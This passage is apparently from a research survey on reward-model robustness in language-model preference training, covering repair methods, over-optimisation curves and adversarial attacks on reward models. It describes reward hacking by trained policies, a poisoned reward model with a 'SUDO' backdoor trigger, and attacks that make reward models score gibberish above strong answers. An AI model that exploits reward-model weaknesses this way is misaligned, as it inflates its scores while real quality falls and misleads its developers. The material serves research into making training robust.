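These comparisons teach the reward model what to respond to. A second set teaches it what to ignore. It takes two existing answers, places them under an unrelated question, and labels them as tied. Neither answer addresses the new question, so any remaining score gap presumably comes from features that shouldn't matter. The loss for a tie with score gap m is

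−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of m.

The loss on a pair labeled as a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap between the two rewards is zero, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and 1.55 for a gap of 3. The tie labels are debatable, because people may prefer one answer even when neither addresses the question. For example, if the question is about gardening, they may prefer a polite refusal to an explanation of how to make a weapon.

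If training only penalizes score differences between paraphrases, a model that gives every answer the same score incurs no penalty. Crome rules out such a model by training on rewritten answers, with a clear score gap required wherever the content differs.

In one experiment, Srivastava and colleagues used an open model, Gemma 3 27B, to write the new examples, and trained pairwise classifiers with 9 billion parameters. Crome raised accuracy on their reconstruction of reWordBench from 60.0% to 67.9%. Accuracy on unedited RewardBench also rose, from 80.6% to 85.2%, so more than half of the gain on edited text may reflect better judgement in general. RRM, a rival method that adds comparisons with answers taken from other prompts, reached 64.7% on edited text and 82.5% on unedited.

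The best way to make tied pairs depended on the test. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from having a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. Srivastava and colleagues also tried tying answers to their own paraphrases, as Wu and colleagues' penalty in effect does. They warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content, and that its stylistic changes may not resemble those found in actual use.

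### Keeping the scores centred

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, locate the cause in the training loss. With W for the final layer's weights and h for the internal representation (the hidden state) that this layer reads, a scalar reward model's score is

‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where the bars denote length and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. Hong and colleagues found that W keeps a length of about 1 throughout training, so the wider score gaps that the Bradley–Terry loss favours have to come from changes in h. The hidden states of the two answers moved further apart as training went on, and by uneven amounts. Hong and colleagues blame the resulting spread in the lengths of h for poor performance on unfamiliar inputs.

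Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the square of the average score in each training batch. In experiments, the lengths of the reward model's hidden-state vectors, h, varied much less with this penalty.

The penalty limits extreme scores less directly than Hong and colleagues' explanation implies. A batch containing scores of 6 and −6 averages zero, so it incurs no penalty. The penalty also pushes every score in a batch by the same amount. Hong and colleagues instead describe a push proportional to each answer's own score, which would come from penalising each squared score separately. Over many random batches, the penalty does discourage the model from scoring both answers to a prompt far above or far below zero. This reduces the arbitrary shifts between prompts that comparisons leave undetermined, but it doesn't limit the score gap within a pair.

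Hong and colleagues tested the method on new prompts, on answers from new language models, and on both together. The regularised models agreed more closely with the reward model that had supplied the labels. With an 8-billion-parameter model and better data, the method also improved accuracy on complex comparisons by more than 5%. None of these tests used small edits, so they measure a different kind of robustness.

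A later paper, *When Distance Distracts* (2025), examines the same training dynamics but offers a different explanation, that pairs with very different representations influence training too much. Its method reweights the pairs instead of restraining the scores. If both explanations are partly right, centring the scores would leave that imbalance in place.

### Repairing a finished model

Retraining isn't always practical, especially for a developer who has downloaded someone else's reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests two fixes that don't change the model's weights. Both use a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once.

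The researchers first used these features to detect flipped pairs. For each kind of edit, they trained a small classifier on the differences between the two answers' features. On the harmlessness data, these classifiers distinguished flipped pairs from clean ones with 92% to 98% accuracy. The paraphrase classifier did little better than chance when it used the layer's raw activity instead. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was nearly perfect for appended phrases but 79% to 96% for paraphrases.

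These figures come from data in which flipped pairs are common. If only one pair in 100 were flipped and the classifier were right 94.6% of the time on both flipped and unflipped pairs, about 15% of the pairs it flagged would actually be flipped.

The first repair, feature steering, finds the 200 features whose activity rises most in edited answers and suppresses them whenever the model scores an answer. The second, residual correction, trains a small linear layer on all the features to adjust the score. Its training loss rewards restoring the right ranking on flipped pairs and penalises adjustments on clean pairs.

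The table shows results on the harmlessness data. "Repaired" is the share of flipped pairs that return to the correct ranking, and "kept" is the share of clean pairs that remain correctly ranked. Without any repair, the two figures would be 0% and 100%, because the researchers used only pairs that the model had ranked correctly before the edit and wrongly after it.

| Reward model | Edit | Steering: repaired | Steering: kept | Correction: repaired | Correction: kept |
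|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 8B | Paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Skywork-V2 8B | Appended phrases | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Skywork-V2 4B | Paraphrase | 44.0% | 76.8% | 33.3% | 93.5% |
| Skywork-V2 4B | Appended phrases | 60.5% | 74.8% | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| Beaver 7B | Paraphrase | 25.5% | 92.3% | 65.3% | 85.2% |
| Beaver 7B | Appended phrases | 39.3% | 91.4% | 100.0% | 86.8% |
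| Poisoned 7B | Paraphrase | 35.4% | 84.8% | 26.6% | 98.1% |
| Poisoned 7B | Appended phrases | 50.4% | 82.5% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Poisoned 7B | "SUDO" trigger | 95.1% | 95.6% | 21.3% | 97.7% |

Correction repaired most of the flips caused by appended phrases. Steering did best against the planted trigger, which activates a small set of features. Flips caused by paraphrases were much harder to repair, and in the two Skywork models most of them remained under both methods. Correction did better on TruthfulQA, where it repaired 52% and 59% of these flips in the two models, but the test sets there were small.

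Detecting a flip is evidently much easier than repairing it, because detection requires only a sign that the pair is unusual, while repair requires identifying the better answer. Suppressing 200 randomly chosen features in the poisoned model repaired 34.8% of the paraphrase flips, almost the same as the 35.4% for the selected features. Steering may therefore repair paraphrase flips mostly by disturbing close rankings, some of which happen to end up in the correct order.

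A repair also has to fix more rankings than it breaks. For paraphrases in the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, correction repaired 20.5% of flipped pairs but broke 6.2% of clean ones. At those rates, it does more good than harm only if at least 23% of pairs are already flipped. For appended phrases, the threshold is about 5%. Both thresholds would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the clean pairs in the test seem to be the unedited versions of pairs that had proved easy to flip, and the same correction might break fewer rankings on more typical pairs.

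### Whether the gains extend to other edits

Several methods improved robustness to edits absent from training. Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, but the average drop from all the other edits fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. Raising α also made the model more robust to a prompt that contains the preferred answer and an instruction to ignore it, an edit very different from a paraphrase. Crome's training examples included none of reWordBench's edits, yet one of its models did better than the baselines on 21 of the 23 edits that Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed.

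Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on added length, repeated phrases, misspelled harmful words and harmful words in capitals. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than ordinary models or those trained with RRM, but they did slightly worse on capitals. Pathmanathan and Huang say they don't claim robustness to every kind of change, such as paraphrases in different styles.

Transfer was much weaker when Tamber and colleagues searched for edits that would fool each trained model, and training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. For example, training against replaced tokens or shifted embeddings did not fully protect a model against inserted sentences. Paraphrase training added so little robustness that the team left it out of their final method, which combines edited characters and words, gradient-guided replacements, inserted sentences and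 shifted embeddings. This combination could protect a model against a given attack better than training on that attack alone.

The results on paraphrase training don't necessarily conflict. A model can learn to rely less on surface features in general, which helps with most fixed edits, and still be sensitive to a few changes that a search will find. The two groups also used different training losses and data, so the type of test may not explain the whole difference.

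The sparse-autoencoder repairs transferred only partially. When the researchers appended new phrases with a different vocabulary to the answers, detection in the larger Skywork model fell from 93.9% to 83.1%, and correction repaired 68.7% of the flips instead of 81.3%. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, detection fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting. It would probably do even worse at catching rewording by real users.

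### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Robustness and accuracy must conflict to some degree when features that a robust model doesn't use help predict the correct answers on a test. For example, a model that stops using the layout of RewardBench's maths answers will lose accuracy there even if it evaluates the mathematics as well as before. Wu and colleagues therefore consider accuracy on edited items the better guide to quality. That argument is plausible for three sections of the benchmark, but on Safety their regularised model did worse on both the original and the edited items.

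The next table shows accuracy on unedited comparisons before and after each of the other methods.

| Method | Reward model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 8B scalar | RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| REFORM | 7B scalar | Anthropic comparisons | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| REFORM | 7B scalar | BeaverTails (safety comparisons) | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Crome | 9B scalar | RewardBench | 79.1% | 85.5% |
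| Feature steering for paraphrases | Skywork-V2 4B | RewardBench 2 | 83.0% | 59.6% |
| Residual correction for paraphrases | Skywork-V2 4B | RewardBench 2 | 83.0% | 83.0% |

REFORM's losses are three and nine pairs out of 512, so they could be due to chance. Adv-RM's gain is also small. Its score fell by about a point on Chat and rose by almost three on Chat Hard. Crome raised overall accuracy by more than 6 points, with most of the improvement on Safety, but also lost about a point on Chat.

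Crome probably improves accuracy because its examples contain new information. A capable language model decides what quality means for each question and writes examples that demonstrate it, which would help a reward model even if robustness weren't a goal. A penalty that only pushes scores to be similar adds no such information, and in Wu and colleagues' results it lowered accuracy on every section.

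However, Tamber and colleagues found that each of their adversarial training methods can improve accuracy as well as robustness. For each method, they chose three strengths that all had a lower loss on held-out comparisons than ordinary training. The weakest and strongest both had a higher loss than the middle one, so accuracy improves up to a point and then declines as training puts more weight on robustness.

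Feature steering was the most damaging method. The 4-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 23 points on RewardBench 2, and the larger one lost 6. On tests of following precise instructions, the larger model fell from 61% to 40%. Part of the drop may be because steering replaces the layer's activity with the autoencoder's approximation, which loses detail even before any feature is suppressed. Residual correction avoids this problem because it keeps the original score and adds to it.

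Even when accuracy and robustness don't trade off, high accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score how well it carried out a written instruction. Some were accurate on average but changed their scores when the instruction was reworded, while others gave stable but wrong scores. Models trained to give rewards were much more stable than general-purpose ones. The researchers concluded that model size alone was not enough for robustness.

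### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A defence may look strong only because it was tested with attacks designed for the undefended model. Adv-RM faced a harder test because each round trains a new attacker against the latest reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. But every round used the same kind of attack, so a different kind might still succeed, as happened with defences for Go programs.

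Tamber and colleagues also ran their 512-step searches directly on the trained models. They found that using fewer steps could make a model look more robust than it is. Their attacks respond to the defended model's scores but are not tailored to weaknesses in a particular defence.

The evidence for the other methods comes from easier tests. Wu and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues, and Pathmanathan and Huang measured robustness with edits that don't depend on the model under test. Hong and colleagues used new prompts and answers, with no attacker. For the sparse-autoencoder repairs, the researchers generated the paraphrases and chose the appended phrases by attacking the original models, then applied the repairs. An attacker with access to a repaired model could search against its corrected score and might find edits that flip the ranking without activating the features the repair relies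 on.

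## Whether brittleness reaches the trained policy

A brittle reward model does harm mainly through what the policy learns. The harm could come from preference flips or from overrated answers, which are bad answers that score highly and may be unlike anything in the training data.

A reward model can be sensitive to rewording without overrating gibberish. If wording shifts every score at random by up to 0.5, many close rankings will flip, but gibberish that would otherwise score 5 points below a good answer will never outrank it. A model could also rank every paraphrase consistently and still overrate gibberish.

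### Why training finds overrated answers

In theory, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. This shifts probability toward higher-scoring answers, whatever produced those scores.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that can give only three answers. Two have a probability of 49% each and acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the other two, the rewards are 0.54 and 0.36 for the common answers and 0.64 for the rare one.

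| Drift penalty β | Share of the rare, overrated answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Light training helps, because it mostly shifts probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. Stronger training makes the policy worse than it was at the start. An ordinary accuracy test would give little warning of this, since the reward model correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers from the starting policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the optimiser doesn't need any representation of the reward model's weakness to exploit it, because keeping the answers with high scores is enough.

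Random sensitivity to wording has a milder effect. It weakens selection for quality but doesn't reverse it. Suppose a developer samples 64 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n). If scores depended only on quality, and quality were normally distributed, the chosen answer would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one. If wording adds normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation as quality, the gain falls to about 1.7. In reinforcement learning, noise without a pattern also largely averages out over many answers, because the policy can't learn to produce it.

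### Where preference flips still matter

A policy can learn from a flip that follows a pattern. Suppose bullet points add 0.4 to any answer's score and 5% of the starting policy's answers have them. With a drift penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy uses bullet points in about 74% of its answers, even if they make no difference to quality. The penalty does little to stop this because bulleted answers were not very rare to begin with.

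Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times as many steps as gave the best results. The policies often still wrote good answers, though with quirks such as excessive formatting. Only 7.6% of test prompts produced an answer that the reward model rated above an ordinary one but a stronger reference model did not.

Flips also matter when a developer uses each score once, with no further training to average out the noise. A filter that keeps answers above a threshold will discard some good answers because of how they are worded. In automatic evaluation, a policy that writes in a style the reward model scores highly will look better than another that is equally good, and testing on more prompts won't remove that advantage.

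During reinforcement learning, a wrong score does the most harm when it changes the sign of an answer's advantage, because training then reinforces an answer it should discourage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that such reversals often cause reward hacking, in which a policy's scores rise while its real quality stalls or falls.

### What an unrestricted search finds

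Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models with Adv-RM. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer but people preferred an ordinary one. The table compares Adv-RM with synonym swaps and with answers from a policy that had been trained for too long.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Synonym swaps | Over-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
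| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83.0% | 13.2% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron 340B | 78.9% | 17.9% | 17.7% |

Four annotators judged the examples without knowing which method had produced them. With 50 examples per method, most of these figures could be off by ten points, but the gap between Adv-RM and the other methods is far larger. Each reward model had its own weakness, and attacks on one model transferred weakly to the others or not at all. This somewhat supports Gleave's proposal to use several helpers of different kinds.

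The attacker in Adv-RM produces more or less readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning, but a fixed token substitution turned its output into non-language before the reward model scored it. The attacker received only the resulting scores, and training included no drift penalty.

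The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. Over 100 test prompts, two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. All 800 outputs from the stronger version outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second Skywork model, built on a different language model, gave the gibberish outputs 16.9 and 14.8, compared with 8.1 for GPT-5.

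The reward model generally gives gibberish low scores. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, and the stronger attack's output averaged −18.2 before training began. Only a search found the high-scoring strings, and some of those were fragile. In the weaker version of the attack, cutting the last eighth of the text lowered the mean score from above 30 to about 7. Scoring slightly altered copies of an answer might therefore expose some exploits of this kind, though an attacker who knew about the check could search for exploits that survive it.

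### Over-optimisation curves

Unlike either attack, ordinary preference training starts from a sensible policy and usually penalises drift. To study this setting, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation against the proxies continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, which researchers call over-optimisation.

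For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R = d(a − b log d),

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the policy's drift, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a drift of about 7 and is back at its starting level by about 55. If b is 0.4, the peak moves to a drift of about 20 and is roughly 30% higher. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training.

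Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. No policy with drift of at most K can then gain more than

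σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 11%, and drift beyond roughly log(2M) can't raise it. Some policy can provably come within a constant factor of this ceiling, even when the labels are noisy.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they selected the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of answers. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The pattern held after they randomly changed a third of the labels, with a slightly looser fit.

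These curves measure the combined effect of all the reward model's errors, so they don't separate sensitivity to wording from overrated answers or from gaps in what the model learned about quality. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, so any mistake it shares with the proxy counts as a success.

### Policies trained with more robust reward models

Four studies changed how they trained the reward model and then evaluated the policy. All four found some improvement in the policy, although the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy barely rose in three of them and fell in the fourth.

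| Study | Aim of the reward model's training | Change in ordinary accuracy | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Match similar prompts with the right answers | Up 1 point | Usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Score paraphrases alike | Down in all four sections of RewardBench | Won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard method |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Reject answers found by an attack | Up 0.7 points | Kept improving for two to three times as many steps |
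| Hong and colleagues | Keep scores centred on zero | Up 0.1 points | Win rate rose from 8.4% to 9.0%, with answers 39% shorter |

In the 2023 experiment by Shen and colleagues, one 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with the original reward model and another with an improved version. People rated both policies' answers to 500 Stack Exchange questions and found little difference in relevance or factual accuracy. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the policy trained with the improved reward model scored 3.89 on single questions, compared with 3.44 for the other policy, and 3.18 on longer exchanges, compared with 2.39. Some of the difference may be luck, because only one policy was trained with each reward model. The improved reward model was also better at noticing changes in meaning, which is a different skill from ignoring changes in wording.

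Wu and colleagues came closer to testing small edits. They sampled 64 answers from an untrained policy and used either the standard or the paraphrase-trained reward model to choose the best. They also fine-tuned policies on the chosen answers. Because the candidates were ordinary answers, the standard model's disadvantage must come from choosing badly among plausible answers, where sensitivity to wording would matter, rather than from far-fetched exploits.

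The evidence is still indirect. The same language model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the training paraphrases and judged the final answers, so the paraphrase-trained reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences. When Wu and colleagues compared only answers of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 and 52% for fine-tuning. Those samples had only 100 to 250 pairs each, too few to distinguish 52% from an even split.

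Adversarial training mainly delayed the point at which the policy got worse. In a simulation with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM improved the best policy only slightly but made later training much more stable. With real preference data, the policy improved for longer, according to three automatic judges, than with ordinary reward models or with ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. RRM was the best of the other methods. These results concern answers that reward models overrate rather than small edits.

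Hong and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy separately with a standard and a centred reward model, each with 3 billion parameters. The gold score stalled in the second half of training with the standard model but kept rising with the centred one. They then repeated the comparison with 8-billion-parameter reward models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers and a correction removes the advantage of length. The centred model improved the result by only 0.6 percentage points, but its policy wrote much shorter answers, which suggests that the policy relied less on length to raise its score.

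The two larger reward models had almost the same overall accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs with subtle differences. The centred model scored higher on the hard pairs (52.1% against 47.8%) but lower on the easy ones. According to earlier research that Hong and colleagues cite, accuracy on the hard pairs predicts a policy's performance best, while accuracy on the easy pairs hardly predicts it. That could explain why overall accuracy is a poor guide to policy performance. However, the standard model was Skywork's published version, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gaps in accuracy.

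### Isolating sensitivity to small edits

Each of these studies replaced the reward model, which changes many of its properties at once. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids this problem by keeping the reward model and changing only how training uses its scores. Its method, SignCert-PO, uses each answer's certified distance Δ, the change in the reward model's final weights needed to reverse the sign of the advantage. It multiplies the advantage by

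1 − ε/Δ,

where ε is a threshold chosen for each batch. An answer with Δ = 2ε gets half its usual weight. An answer with Δ = ε/2 gets a weight of −1, so training pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

The researchers measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's output to a human-written reference. The first three columns of results are for summarisation, and the last is for AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following test.

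| Policy | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Discounting fragile scores helped greatly in two cases and made almost no difference in the other two. Throughout training in the Pythia experiments, discounting reduced the number of advantages with the wrong sign. The benefit was largest when the reward model had trained on only 116,000 comparisons and shrank as the data grew.

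This is the best evidence that fragile scores harm a policy, but here fragility means sensitivity to changes in the reward model's weights. Δ also tracks sensitivity to embedding noise, which is different from sensitivity to paraphrases or typos. Answers with a small Δ also often score close to the group's average, so SignCert-PO may work partly by ignoring answers with near-average scores, which would help even if wording had no effect on scores.

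No published study appears to cleanly isolate how a reward model's sensitivity to small edits affects the trained policy. A study could do this by training policies with two reward models that are equally accurate and equally hard to exploit but have different flip rates. Reward models with similar accuracy and different stability may not be hard to find, since *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* found that accuracy and stability do not always go together in models that score robots.

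Another option would be to keep one reward model and average each answer's score over several paraphrases during training. If the policy improved, sensitivity to wording would be a likely cause of the original shortfall, but not the only possible one, because averaging would also lower the scores of exploits that paraphrasing removes.

### Whether accuracy near the policy is enough

The experiments support part of Greenblatt's argument that, with a drift penalty and fresh labels, accuracy near the current policy is enough.

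The drift penalty can rule out most gibberish. In the attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues, the best gibberish scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers and ran to 2,048 tokens. With β = 0.01, the penalty would cancel that advantage if the text added more than about 1.3 units of drift per token. A random token adds around 10 units. Repetitive text, like the attack's output, adds less because language models soon assign high probability to the repeated tokens. A weak penalty might therefore not be enough by itself, but ordinary training could reinforce such text only if the policy first produced it by chance.

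The drift penalty doesn't keep the reward model accurate on the answers the policy writes. In the summarisation experiments with SignCert-PO, the reward model's accuracy on those answers fell towards 50% as ordinary training continued, even with the penalty. The gold score peaked at a drift of about 100 and then declined, while the reward model's own score kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but SignCert-PO ended with a gold score above that peak. The penalty was still needed in these experiments, because both ordinary training and SignCert-PO collapsed with a tenth of the usual penalty.

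Nobody in those experiments collected fresh labels, which are central to Greenblatt's argument. Gleave worried that the number of labels needed might grow exponentially. Under the formula of Aouad and colleagues with p = 1, doubling the maximum gain from 100 comparisons takes about 800 million comparisons. This seems to support Gleave's worry, but much of the growth reflects how rare exceptionally good answers are. The formula also assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about any other, and that people choose all the comparisons in advance. The second assumption does not hold for fresh labels, because people judge answers that the policy has just learned to write. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

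Adv-RM provides more direct evidence because it works like a faster version of fresh labelling. Two rounds of about 1,000 corrected pairs were enough to stop the attack, so developers evidently don't have to correct every exploit individually, at least when the exploits are of the same general kind.

Fresh labels help only if the labeller recognises the bad answer. People recognised most of Adv-RM's attacks, but AI judges, which now provide many of the labels, were less reliable. Of the attacks on the reward model Llama-Nemotron 70B, people rated 83% as successful, DeepSeek-R1 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. The AI judges' figures are somewhat low because a verdict counted only if the judge gave it again when the answers were swapped. Even so, a developer who relied on Llama 405B for fresh labels would probably leave many of these errors uncorrected. Llama 405B and the reward model also come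 from the same family of language models, so they may miss some of the same errors.

Direct preference optimisation removes the separate reward model, but over-optimisation persists. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with this and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for quality. Win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for separate reward models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the decline in quality can begin before the first pass over the training data is complete.

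Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. Models relied more on simple features such as length when they were smaller or when a stricter drift limit kept them closer to the starting policy. This supports Gleave's suspicion that the weakness had moved into the implicit reward. It also means that staying close to the starting policy doesn't stop a policy from learning superficial cues.
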